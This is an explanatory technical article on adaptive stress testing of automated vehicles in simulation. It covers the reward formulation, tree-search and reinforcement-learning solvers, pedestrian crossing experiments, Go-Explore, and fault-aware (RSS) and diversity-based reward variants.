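# Adaptive stress testing of automated vehicles in pedestrian and traffic scenarios

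## What is adaptive stress testing, and why use it on automated vehicles?

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding failures of a safety-critical system in simulation. A search algorithm controls things normally left to chance, such as a pedestrian's movements or the error in a sensor's distance measurement. It tries one sequence of these disturbances after another, using the results of each run to look for the most probable sequence that makes the system fail. For an automated vehicle, the failure is usually a collision.

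The method comes from aviation. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) to look for near mid-air collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), and Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied it to a commercial trucking system in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

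AST searches for probable failures because it is too easy to find failures of any kind. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane of the ego vehicle (the vehicle that the software under test is driving) so late that no driver could avoid the crash. A list of such cases would be of little use to an engineer. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso et al., 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the overall probability of failure. AST is a method for the second task, and by itself it does not estimate the overall probability.

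In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) describe two uses for the failure that adaptive stress testing finds. It can reveal a fault for engineers to repair, and its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure sequence. The bound holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and they warn that the search can settle on a less likely one.

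### Where a disturbance can enter

Driving software is usually a chain of modules called a driving stack. Detection finds objects in camera, radar or lidar data. Tracking combines successive detections to estimate each object's position and motion. Prediction estimates where each object will go next, planning chooses a path and speed for the vehicle, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

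An error early in the chain does not necessarily affect braking. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of test methods, gives the example of a camera that misses the vehicle ahead in a single frame because of sudden glare. The tracker will very likely compensate for the missed detection. If the later modules do not compensate for such an error, the vehicle may fail to brake in time for a pedestrian. Even then, harm results only in a dangerous situation, such as following another vehicle closely on a highway. A serious failure therefore tends to require several things to go wrong in a particular order, which is why AST searches over whole sequences of disturbances.

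Disturbances can arise outside the vehicle, in the behaviour of pedestrians and other drivers, or inside it, as errors in sensor and detector output. In the crossing test, Koren and colleagues let the search control both kinds. It sets each pedestrian's acceleration and adds errors to the position and velocity that the car measures. The tracker filters these measurements before the driver model acts on them. Warner and colleagues disturb only the other vehicle's perceived position, not its driving.

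The point where the search introduces a disturbance determines which modules a test exercises. If the search adds an error to a measured position, the test exercises the modules downstream, but no real detector needs to run. The detector's mistakes are represented only as numbers with an assumed distribution. This distribution is part of the disturbance model, which assigns a probability to every disturbance the search can apply, so that slight measurement errors are common and large ones are rare.

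### Why road miles and random simulation fall short

Driving a vehicle is the obvious way to find out how it fails, and *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far an automated fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of doing so. The distance is ln(0.05) / ln(R), where R is the probability that a fleet with the human rate drives one mile without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating the automated fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

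Fleets are much larger now. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is enough to compare it with human drivers on the more common kinds of crash, and the company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. Most of its figures also combine many software releases, because splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics. The company assesses each new release by other means before it goes on the road. A developer who wants to find faults in next month's software cannot wait for that software to be driven enough miles to reveal them.

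Simulation is faster and hurts nobody. Its simplest form is Monte Carlo testing, in which the computer draws every disturbance at random from the disturbance model and engineers wait for a failure, which can take a long time. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, simulated a car with noisy sensors at a four-way intersection and recorded 5,020 collisions in roughly 800 million random runs over three weeks. A separate batch of 130,000 runs in the same paper had a higher but still low collision rate, about 2 in 10,000. The car in these runs followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple car-following formula that is much less capable than a commercial planner. In the trucking study, 2,000 random runs produced no collisions.

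*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty to the combination of rare critical events and a driving environment with a very large number of dimensions. Each further time step multiplies the number of possible futures. If a collision requires a sensor to err in the same direction at five successive steps, and each error has a one in ten chance, random sampling will produce the sequence once in 100,000 attempts on average. A search that measures the distance between the vehicles can detect that the first error brought them closer together, keep that error, and vary the next one. It needs about ten attempts per step, or fifty in all.

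The example makes the search look more effective than it usually is, because real feedback is seldom so clear. If only the collision itself indicates progress, the search loses most of its advantage. Another drawback is that the solver no longer draws disturbances at their natural frequency, so the share of its runs that end in a collision is not the probability of a collision on the road.

### The loop and the reward

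AST has two main parts. The simulator contains the system under test together with the road, the sensors and the other road users. The solver is the algorithm that chooses the disturbances. Koren and colleagues, in their 2020 formulation, connect the two through only three functions:

- *Initialize* puts the simulator back to a given starting state.
- *Step* applies one disturbance, lets the system under test react, and moves the simulation forward by one time step. It returns the probability of that step and an indication of whether a failure has occurred.
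- *Is-terminal* returns true if a failure has occurred or if the run has reached its time limit.

A run at a pedestrian crossing begins with a call to *initialize*. The solver then picks a disturbance. For example, the pedestrian might speed up slightly while the car's sensors place them half a metre too far back. *Step* moves the pedestrian, passes the false measurement to the driving software, and moves the car according to the software's response. A reward function scores the outcome, and the solver uses the score to choose better disturbances in future. The cycle repeats until *is-terminal* returns true, and then the next run starts from the beginning.

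What the solver has to find can be stated exactly. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the disturbances in a run, let p(x) be the probability of a disturbance under the disturbance model, and let E be the set of simulator states that count as failures. The task is then to

maximise p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ), subject to the run ending in E.

Each probability may depend on the state of the simulation at that step. Lee and colleagues assume that the disturbances at different steps are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied. For continuous quantities such as acceleration, p is a probability density.

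This is a problem for reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that learn by trial and error to make a series of decisions with the highest total reward. Such algorithms add up rewards, whereas the task above is to maximise a product, under a condition about how the run ends. The reward function translates one into the other:

| Situation at the time step | Reward |
|---|---|
| A failure has occurred | 0 |
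| The run has reached its time limit without a failure | −α − β × d |
| The run continues | log p(x) |

Here α is a large constant, d measures how far the run was from a failure, such as the final distance between the car and the pedestrian, and β is the weight on d. The distance term is optional. It lets the solver distinguish a near miss from a wide one before it has found any collision, and the solver needs this feedback to search efficiently.

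Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, since log(a × b) = log a + log b. A run that ends in a collision after three disturbances with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 scores about −0.69 − 0.69 − 1.61 = −3.0, the natural logarithm of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. A second collision, with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, scores about −9.2, the logarithm of 0.0001. The more likely collision always scores higher, because the logarithm increases with its argument. A third run, with three very ordinary disturbances and no collision, loses almost nothing on probability but incurs the penalty for not colliding. If α is 10,000, it scores below −10,000 and ranks below both collisions.

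The penalty must be large for this ordering to hold. If the likeliest collision has a total reward of −500 and the penalty is only 100, an uneventful run scores better, and the solver learns not to cause collisions. Discounting later rewards, which is common in reinforcement learning, would also make the total differ from the log-probability of the sequence, so Lee and colleagues don't discount. Their reward distinguishes failures only by likelihood, so a light touch at walking pace counts as much as an equally likely fatal impact, unless the tester defines E more narrowly.

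### Why the driving software can stay a black box

The solver does not need access to the internals of the driving software. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) contrasts this black-box testing with white-box validation, which uses knowledge of a system's internals to prove that it has certain safety properties. Black-box testing suits a wider range of systems, particularly those that contain neural networks, but a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists.

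A search has to return to promising moments and try something different from there, but many simulators cannot save and restore their complete state. Lee and colleagues faced this problem with ACAS X, which they received as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. They solved it by replaying the simulation. The solver controls everything in the simulation that would otherwise be random, so the same starting state and disturbances always lead to the same state. The solver can therefore identify a hidden state by the list of disturbances that led to it. To return to step 40, it resets the simulator and applies the first 39 disturbances again.

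The same property makes each failure reproducible, so an engineer can rerun the sequence and see the same collision. This requires the solver to control *all* the randomness. A planner that draws its own random numbers, or whose decisions vary with how fast the computer runs, may behave differently on the second run. Warner and colleagues show that the method needs little access to the planner's software. They exchange messages between the learning algorithm and the simulator, and leave the commercial planner's code unchanged.

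### Two kinds of solver

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) stores what it has tried in the form of a tree. The root is the starting state, each branch is a disturbance, and each path down from the root is a sequence of disturbances. In the version by Lee and colleagues, the solver does not specify disturbances directly. It supplies a seed, a starting value for the simulator's random number generator, and the simulator derives the disturbance from it. Every run starts at the root and follows existing branches, choosing at each fork the one with the highest value of

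Q + c × √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average total reward obtained from that branch onward, N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of times the solver has taken the branch, and c is a constant. The square root is large for branches that the solver has seldom tried, so it does not commit too early to the first decent result. The number of branches at a fork may grow only slowly with the number of visits, as otherwise the solver would keep opening new ones and learn little about any. On leaving the known tree, it adds one new node and completes the run with random seeds. The rewards then update the averages along the path, and the algorithm keeps a separate record of the best run so far.

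Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network. In Koren and colleagues' solver for the crossing, the network receives the relative positions and velocities of the car and the pedestrians. It outputs the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, from which the solver draws the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that disturbances that led to a higher total reward become more likely, and it limits each adjustment to keep the learning stable. Warner and colleagues use a newer algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, which trains for high reward while keeping some randomness in the choices.

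The network solver can reuse more from earlier attempts than the tree search can. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so once the tree search has found a collision, it can only find a version with a slightly gentler pedestrian turn by chance, using another seed. A network can shift its output by a small amount, and what it learns in one state also affects its behaviour in similar states. However, it requires the simulation's positions and velocities, which the tree search does not. It can also concentrate too much on one solution. In the trucking study, the trained network's collisions all followed much the same pattern.

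## How does the pedestrian crossing test work, and what did it find?

Koren and colleagues presented the first test of AST on an automated vehicle at a conference in 2018. They chose the simplest scene that would show the difference between the two kinds of solver: one car, one or two pedestrians, and no other traffic. They tested a driver model that they knew to be unsafe, so the experiment shows whether the search can find a known weakness and how much simulation it needs to do so. The results are not evidence about the cars on the road today, whose software is far more capable.

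### The road and the starting positions

The car approaches a crosswalk on a neighbourhood road with one lane in each direction. Positions are measured in metres from the point where the centre line of the crosswalk meets the centre line of the car's lane. The x-axis runs along the road in the car's direction of travel, and the y-axis runs across the road from the near side to the far side. The car drives along y = 0 with a target speed of 25 miles per hour (11.17 m/s).

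The paper does not give every dimension, but the research group's code does. DRL-AST's *Tutorial*, the guide to that code, defines the road as the strip from y = −1.5 m to y = 4.5 m. A collision occurs when a pedestrian is within 2.5 m of the car's position along the road and within 1.4 m across it. With curbs at the edges of this strip, the three starting configurations are as follows.

| Scenario | Pedestrian | Starting y | Distance to the curb | Initial velocity |
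|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only one | −2.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.4 m/s towards the far side |
| 2 | Only one | −4.0 m | 2.5 m | 1.4 m/s towards the far side |
| 3 | First | −2.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.4 m/s towards the far side |
| 3 | Second | 5.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.4 m/s towards the near side |

Elsewhere the paper gives the initial walking speed as 1.5 m/s, but it does not give the car's starting distance. The calculations below use 35 m, the value in both Koren and colleagues' 2020 formulation and the code.

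### Six disturbances per pedestrian

At each time step, the search sets six numbers for each pedestrian. Two are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road. The other four are errors in the car's measurements, two for the pedestrian's position and two for the velocity. With two pedestrians, there are twelve numbers per step.

The disturbance model gives each number its own Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, centred on zero. The most likely pedestrian therefore walks straight on at a constant speed, and the most likely measurement has no error. The variances are 0.1 for acceleration along the road, 0.01 for acceleration across it, and 0.1 for each measurement error. These correspond to standard deviations of about 0.32 m/s², 0.1 m/s², and 0.32 m for position errors or 0.32 m/s for velocity errors. The search therefore penalises veering towards the car less than speeding up or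 slowing down by the same amount.

Koren and colleagues acknowledge that this pedestrian model is crude and leave a more realistic one to later work. Real pedestrians react to the car, to where they are on the road, and to whatever has their attention.

The code also limits the size of disturbances. DRL-AST allows accelerations of up to 1 m/s² in either direction, but measurement errors only between 0 and 1. A positive error in y makes someone coming from the near side seem further into the road than they are, so the search could not use it to make an approaching pedestrian appear to be behind the curb. A later version of the code, described in AST Toolbox's *Tutorial*, allows errors from −3 to 3 when there is one pedestrian, which makes that kind of failure possible.

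### How the car tracks a pedestrian

The measurements pass through an alpha-beta tracker, a simple filter that estimates position and velocity. At every step it does three things:

1. It predicts the new position by adding velocity × time step to the old estimate.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the measured position. The difference is the residual, r.
3. It adds α × r to the predicted position and (β / time step) × r to the velocity.

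Here α is 0.85 and β is 0.005. Suppose the time step is 0.1 seconds and a false measurement places the pedestrian 0.5 m behind the prediction. The tracker moves its position estimate back by 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 m and lowers its velocity estimate by (0.005 / 0.1) × 0.5 = 0.025 m/s. A sudden position error therefore shifts the position estimate by most of the error but barely changes the velocity estimate.

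The error does not last, because an accurate measurement at the next step removes 85% of it, leaving about 6 cm. To keep the car's estimate wrong for a second, the search has to add new errors throughout that second, and each one makes the sequence less probable.

The tracker in the DRL-AST code computes its residual from position alone and never uses the measured velocity. Two of the six disturbances therefore have no effect on the car, although the search is still penalized for them.

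### How the car decides to brake

The system under test is a modified Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The original formula calculates an acceleration from the car's speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead, and the speed Δv at which the gap is closing:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²],

where s* = s₀ + v × T + v × Δv / (2√(a × b)).

Here s* is the target gap. If the actual gap is much larger, the last term in the brackets is small and the car accelerates towards its desired speed v₀. If the gap is smaller than s*, the car brakes. In the code, the maximum acceleration a is 3 m/s², the comfortable braking rate b is 2 m/s², the time gap T is 1.5 seconds, and the minimum gap s₀ is 4 m. Braking cannot exceed 9 m/s², a hard emergency stop.

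Koren and colleagues adapted the formula by treating the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. A person crossing the road has almost no velocity along it, so the vehicle brakes as it would for a stationary car and stops before the crosswalk. At 11.17 m/s, the desired gap is 4 + 16.8 + 25.5 = 46.2 m, with each figure rounded separately to the nearest tenth. For a pedestrian standing 35 m ahead, the formula gives a deceleration of 3 × (46.2 / 35)² = 5.2 m/s². Below about 27 m, the deceleration reaches the limit of 9 m/s².

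The car drives cautiously only when a pedestrian is in the road. If everyone is on the pavement, it holds its desired speed, even when someone is walking straight towards the curb.

### What one step costs

The reward has the three cases described earlier, with these values:

| Situation at the time step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car has hit a pedestrian | 0 |
| The run has reached its time limit without a collision | −10,000 − 1,000 × distance to the closest pedestrian |
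| The run continues | −log(1 + M) |

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from the average one, with each component measured in its own standard deviations. Because the six components are independent here, M is the square root of the sum of their squares, each divided by that component's variance.

Suppose that in one step the pedestrian accelerates at 0.3 m/s² along the road and 0.1 m/s² across it, and the car's measurement of y is wrong by 0.2 m. The other three errors are zero. Then

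M² = 0.3² / 0.1 + 0.1² / 0.01 + 0.2² / 0.1 = 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 2.3,

so M is about 1.52 and the reward is −log(2.52), or about −0.92. A step with no disturbance has M = 0 and costs nothing. The formula is a stand-in for the log-probability, which it does not equal, though a less likely step always gets a lower reward.

The deep reinforcement learning solver also discounts later rewards by 1% per step during training, which Lee and colleagues had avoided. A penalty at step 50 therefore counts for about 60% as much as the same penalty at the start, which slightly favors postponing unlikely disturbances.

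### What the two solvers found

Both solvers found collisions in all three scenarios. For each, Koren and colleagues report the total reward of the final collision (closer to zero is better) and the number of calls to the simulator's *step* function. Calls are a fairer measure than running time because the two solvers were separate programs and most of the computing went into the simulator.

| Scenario | MCTS: calls | MCTS: reward | MCTS: reward with sensor errors set to zero | Deep RL: calls | Deep RL: reward |
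|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 800,000 | −62 |
| 2 | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1.61 billion | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep reinforcement learning found a better-scoring collision than tree search every time. It needed 0.16% as many calls as tree search in scenario 1, 43% in scenario 2 and 0.06% in scenario 3, so Koren and colleagues' claim that it needed less than 1% does not hold for scenario 2.

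Their way of counting calls also favours the network. For tree search, they averaged the number of calls needed to reach a first collision over 100 runs, then multiplied the average by 100 to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single run of tree search therefore averaged about 4.9 million calls in scenario 1, 18,500 in scenario 2, and 16.1 million in scenario 3. Without the multiplication, the network's advantage shrinks to a factor of about 6 in scenario 1 and about 16 in scenario 3. In scenario 2, tree search reached its first collision with about 2% of the network's calls.

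That comparison is also slightly unfair to the network, because its total includes the simulator calls it used to improve the collision after finding it. The safest conclusion is that the network needed much less simulation when a collision required unusual behaviour from the pedestrian. When almost any ordinary walk led to a collision, tree search found one quickly but did not refine it well.

#### Why tree search could not remove the sensor errors

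Much of the difference in reward comes from sensor errors that did not contribute to the collision. The pedestrian's movement matters far more than the measurement errors in these scenarios, so a good solution leaves nearly all the errors at zero, as the network's solutions did. The tree search's solutions had small errors throughout the sequence, and the accumulated penalties for these errors account for 60 of the 69 points between the two solvers in scenario 1.

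The cause is the use of random seeds, each of which fixes every disturbance in a step. Lee and colleagues point out that each seed yields a different sample because the disturbances are continuous. A disturbance is practically never exactly zero, and all four being zero at once is even less likely. Tree search can discard a seed, but it cannot keep a seed's useful acceleration while removing its measurement errors.

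Even ordinary noise lowers the reward considerably. If all six disturbances are random draws from the model, the average reward is about −1.2 per step, or about −36 over thirty steps. The network, in contrast, outputs a separate centre for each disturbance and learns how widely to spread its draws, so it can bring the errors close to zero without changing the accelerations.

With two pedestrians, one seed sets the movements of both, so tree search also cannot improve one pedestrian's path without redrawing the other's. Koren and colleagues attribute tree search's poor result in scenario 3 to this coupling. The first pedestrian in that scenario is not hit but still adds to the cost. In the tree search's solution, this pedestrian holds course for a while and then accelerates hard towards the far side. In the network's solution, the pedestrian turns slightly right at the start and then walks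 on with very little acceleration.

#### The collisions

In scenario 1, a pedestrian who keeps walking is safe. They step off the curb after 0.36 seconds, when the car is still 31 m away and has plenty of room to stop. Even without braking, the car would need 2.9 seconds to reach them, and they would be out of its path after about 2.4 seconds. The search therefore has to put the pedestrian back in danger, and both solvers did so by turning the pedestrian towards the car. In the tree search's version, the pedestrian nearly stops and then veers hard left into the car. The network found a smoother curve, which is slightly more likely because it needs less acceleration.

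Scenario 3 ends similarly, with the car hitting the second pedestrian. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for both collisions and say a designer can't learn anything from them about how to improve the car.

In Scenario 2, by contrast, the pedestrian does almost nothing unusual. The collision the network found has a total cost of only 1.7, less than that of two steps like the one worked out above. Koren and colleagues blame the car for this collision because it looks only for people already in the crosswalk, not for those approaching it.

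### The curb fault in numbers

How much time does this leave the car? The answer depends on the pedestrian's speed, and the sources disagree about it. The 2018 paper lists 1.4 m/s, while the code and the 2020 formulation both use 1.0 m/s. The table below works through both speeds, using the following assumptions:

- The car starts 35 m from the centre line of the crosswalk and drives at 11.17 m/s until it reacts.
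- The pedestrian starts at y = −4 m, walks straight across at constant speed, and counts as being in the road from y = −1.5 m.
- The measurements are exact, and the car brakes at 9 m/s² the moment the pedestrian passes the curb.
- Contact occurs 2.5 m before the car's position reaches the pedestrian's.

| | Pedestrian at 1.4 m/s | Pedestrian at 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the curb | 1.79 s | 2.50 s |
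| Car's distance from the centre line at that moment | 15.1 m | 7.1 m |
| Time until the car reaches the centre line, without braking | 1.35 s | 0.63 s |
| Room to stop before contact | 12.6 m | 4.6 m |
| Stopping distance, v² / (2 × 9) | 6.9 m | 6.9 m |
| Result | The car stops in time | The car hits the pedestrian at about 6.5 m/s |

Under these assumptions, a pedestrian walking at a steady pace is hit only at speeds between roughly 0.8 and 1.1 m/s. A faster pedestrian steps off the curb while the car is still far enough away to stop. The slower pedestrian who is hit steps off 0.7 seconds later, when the car has driven another 8 m at full speed. Anyone slower than about 0.8 m/s reaches the lane after the car has passed.

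In 2018, Koren and colleagues wrote that the pedestrian's average behaviour in scenario 2 should lead to a collision. No collision follows if the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s and the car starts 35 m away and brakes at 9 m/s², and a total penalty of 1.7 leaves little room for the disturbances needed to cause one. At least one of these values was probably different in the actual experiment. Either a starting distance below about 29 m or a braking limit below 5 m/s² would be enough to explain the collision.

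The fault exists whichever of these explanations is correct. A car that responded to the approaching pedestrian from the start would have 32.5 m to stop, and would need only 31.2 m even at the comfortable braking rate of 2 m/s². Because the model does not respond until the pedestrian crosses the curb, the result is an emergency stop or a collision. The paper recommends extending the car's sensing range beyond the curb.

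Koren and colleagues already knew about this weakness. They say in their description of the driver model that it is unsafe for this reason, and that they aimed to show that AST can provoke bad driving. They showed that a solver with no information about the curb rule could find a collision that exposes it.

### What the distance penalty does

Until the search finds a collision, the rewards at individual steps only favour ordinary behaviour, which usually leads away from collisions. The distance penalty counteracts this. A run that ends with the pedestrian 10 m from the car scores about −20,000, and one that ends with the pedestrian 3 m away scores about −13,000, so the solver learns to bring the two together and eventually makes them collide. The penalty is a rough guide because it uses the distance at the end of the run, not the closest approach. A run in which the car misses the pedestrian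 by a few centimetres and drives on can score worse than one that ends with the pedestrian standing safely in front of a stationary car.

A tester cannot always supply such a measure of closeness. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) asked whether a different solver, Go-Explore, could work without one. Go-Explore had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player must complete a long series of actions before scoring any points.

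Its first phase keeps a pool of promising moments, called cells. The version for AST identifies each cell by its time step number and a rounded value of the disturbance applied there, so the solver does not need access to the simulator's internal state. The solver repeatedly picks a cell, replays the disturbances that led to it, and tries random disturbances from that point on. It more often picks cells that it has rarely visited or whose continuations have scored well. Any new cell goes into the pool, and a better route to an existing cell replaces the old one.

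Koren and Kochenderfer ran it against tree search and deep reinforcement learning on the same crossing, with the same six disturbances and a similar driver model, in three settings:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrian's starting y | −4 m | −6 m | −6 m |
| Maximum length of a run | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 50 steps of 0.1 s | 100 steps of 0.05 s |
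| Deep reinforcement learning | Found the likeliest failure | Found none | Found none |
| Tree search | Found failures | Found likelier failures than Go-Explore | Found none |
| Go-Explore | Found the least likely failures | Found failures | Found failures |

The hard setting covers the same five seconds as the medium one, but the search has to make twice as many decisions. That change alone made tree search fail. Go-Explore's scores, adjusted for the additional steps, were about the same as in the medium setting.

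The experiment does not show whether removing the distance penalty caused deep reinforcement learning to fail, because the pedestrian's starting position also changed between the easy and medium settings. Average pedestrian behaviour leads to a collision from −4 m but not from −6 m, where a pedestrian walking at 1.0 m/s would need 4.5 seconds to reach the curb and the car would pass the crosswalk after 3.1 seconds. Running the network from −6 m with the penalty would have separated the two effects.

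The runs were also short. Each solver had 100 iterations with a batch size of 500. If the batch size counts simulator steps, as it did in the earlier code, each solver had 50,000 steps in total, a sixteenth of what the network used in scenarios 1 and 2 in 2018. The network found nothing in that run, but a longer one might have ended differently.

Go-Explore's second phase, the backward algorithm, takes a failure that a solver has found and tries to make it more likely. It trains a neural network starting from the last step of the failure, then from the step before, and so on back to the beginning. Because each stage starts close to a known collision, the network does not have to find one by itself. Koren and Kochenderfer applied this phase to the results of all three solvers, and it improved every one. In the easy setting, the refined results of tree search and deep reinforcement learning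 came very close to the best possible score of zero. In the medium setting, refined tree search still beat refined Go-Explore. Part of the improvement may come from additional simulation, since the second phase used batches of 5,000, ten times as large as in the first.

The two approaches can be combined by using a tree-based search to find a collision and a network to refine it. Koren developed this combination further in a doctoral thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation* (2021), which also introduced the AST Toolbox, an open-source package containing all three solvers. The distance penalty is optional in the package's crossing example but on by default. AST Toolbox recommends using it where possible because it improves the results and shortens training.

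## How can the search find collisions the car should have avoided?

The plain AST reward treats all collisions alike, whoever caused them. With this reward, both solvers in the first crossing test found collisions in which pedestrians turned into the car's path, which didn't show the designers how to improve the car. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes a more extreme case, in which a pedestrian runs into a car that has already stopped. No driving software can prevent that collision, yet the solver receives the full reward for it.

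The problem gets worse as driving software improves. If a car stops reliably for ordinary pedestrians, the most likely remaining collision may be one in which a pedestrian walks into the stopped car.

Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. The first counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke certain driving rules beforehand. The second gives the solver extra reward for collisions that differ from those it has already found. They tested both at a crosswalk, where the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the car.

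### A rule for assigning fault

The driving rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model by three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out to turn the legal duty of care into formulas that a computer can check. The central one gives the distance that a vehicle must keep from a road user ahead of it who is moving in the same direction or standing still:

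d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂),

or zero if the result is negative. The vehicle behind has speed v₁ and response time ρ. In the worst case, it accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at b₁, the least braking that the rules require. The road user ahead has speed v₂ and brakes at no more than b₂. The first two terms are the distance that the rear vehicle covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance that the road user ahead covers while stopping.

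Corso and colleagues set ρ to zero, a to 0.1 g, and both braking rates to 0.7 g, or 6.86 m/s². For a car driving at 11.17 m/s towards a stationary person, only the third term remains:

d = 11.17² / (2 × 6.86) = 9.1 m.

A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance. With their parameters and a car driving straight ahead, this distance is 1.0 m for a pedestrian walking towards the lane at 1.0 m/s and 2.0 m for one walking at 1.4 m/s.

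A situation is dangerous when both distances are too short. The *proper response* then depends on which of them became too short last:

- If it was the distance along the road, the car must brake at 0.7 g or harder, once the response time has passed, until the distance is safe again.
- If it was the sideways distance, both parties must stop moving sideways towards each other. A car that is driving straight ahead already complies and does not have to brake.

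Anyone who does not respond properly before a collision is responsible for it, and both parties can be.

The curb fault from the first crossing test illustrates the braking rule. As before, the car starts 35 m from the crosswalk and the pedestrian walks at 1.0 m/s from y = −4 m. The sideways gap falls below 1.0 m after 1.6 seconds, but the car still has almost 15 m of free road. At 2.1 seconds it has only 9.1 m left, so it must brake. The driver model does not brake until the pedestrian passes the curb at 2.5 seconds. Its response is improper for 0.4 seconds, or about 13% of the run, which ends in a collision after 3.0 seconds.

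In an example from Corso and colleagues, a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car. The car slows down as the pedestrian approaches and does not move sideways, so its response is proper at every step even though the run ends in a collision.

### Putting fault into the search

For each run, Corso and colleagues calculate f, the fraction of time steps at which the car's response was improper. A collision belongs to the new failure set only if f exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 10% would keep the curb collision above and a threshold of 20% would discard it. They do not report the value they used. The reward becomes:

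| Situation at the time step | Reward |
|---|---|
| A collision has occurred and f is above the threshold | 0 |
| The run has reached its time limit without such a collision | −α − β × f |
| The run continues | −M |

M is again the Mahalanobis distance. The fraction f replaces the final distance between car and pedestrian as a guide for runs that have not yet produced a failure. Corso and colleagues assume that a run with more improper steps is closer to a collision.

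The printed formula has the wrong sign for this purpose. With α = 10,000 and β = 1,000, the values in the plain reward, a run with 20% improper steps scores −10,200 and a run with none scores −10,000, so the solver would learn to avoid improper driving. This may be only a misprint, but even with the sign reversed, f is a weaker guide than distance because it stays at zero until the situation becomes dangerous. A pedestrian who misses the car by 3 m and one who misses it by 30 m would get the same score.

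Corso and colleagues compared the two rewards on the crossing with one pedestrian. They trained the network solver with each reward, sampled 1,000 disturbance sequences, and kept those that ended in a collision. With the plain reward, the car did nothing improper in the most common kind of collision. With the RSS reward, every collision included some improper steps, and in most of them the car's response was improper for more than a quarter of the run. In a typical example, the car does not stop for a pedestrian who walks out in front of it.

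This shows that the solver can learn to satisfy the new criterion. It is weaker evidence that the collisions are more useful, because the same rules were used to train the solver and to judge its results. Corso and colleagues attribute the car's failure to brake in the example to sensor noise, meaning that the search had given it false measurements. The car's braking rule may be sound, and the fault may lie in how its software handles bad data. RSS assigns responsibility to the vehicle as a whole, so an engineer still has to find out which module failed.

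### Paying for variety

The second change compares the path of a new failure with the paths of earlier ones, and requires no judgement about fault. It divides each path into the same number of segments and represents each segment by its centre. The dissimilarity of two paths is the average distance between their corresponding centres. For example, if two paths have three segments each, and their corresponding centres are 1 m, 2 m and 3 m apart, their dissimilarity is 2 m.

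The modified reward gives a failure γ times its average dissimilarity to the best failures found so far, instead of the zero it gets under the plain reward. The constant γ sets how much novelty counts relative to likelihood. With a large γ, an unusual collision can score higher than a more probable one, so the search no longer looks strictly for the most likely failure.

For this test, Corso and colleagues used two cars and two pedestrians. The pedestrians start 3 m on either side of the lane's centre line and walk towards each other at 0.5 m/s. The first car is 20 m from the crosswalk and drives at 11.1 m/s. The second is 17 m behind it and drives at 12.5 m/s. A run fails if the first car comes within 0.5 m of a pedestrian or the two cars come within 0.5 m of each other. Tree search ran for the same number of iterations with each reward and returned its 25 best failures:

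| Type of failure | Plain reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Car and car | 0 | 6 |

In all 25 failures under the plain reward, the first car stops well short of the crosswalk, and a pedestrian then moves too close to it. These failures show only that the car stops for people in the road.

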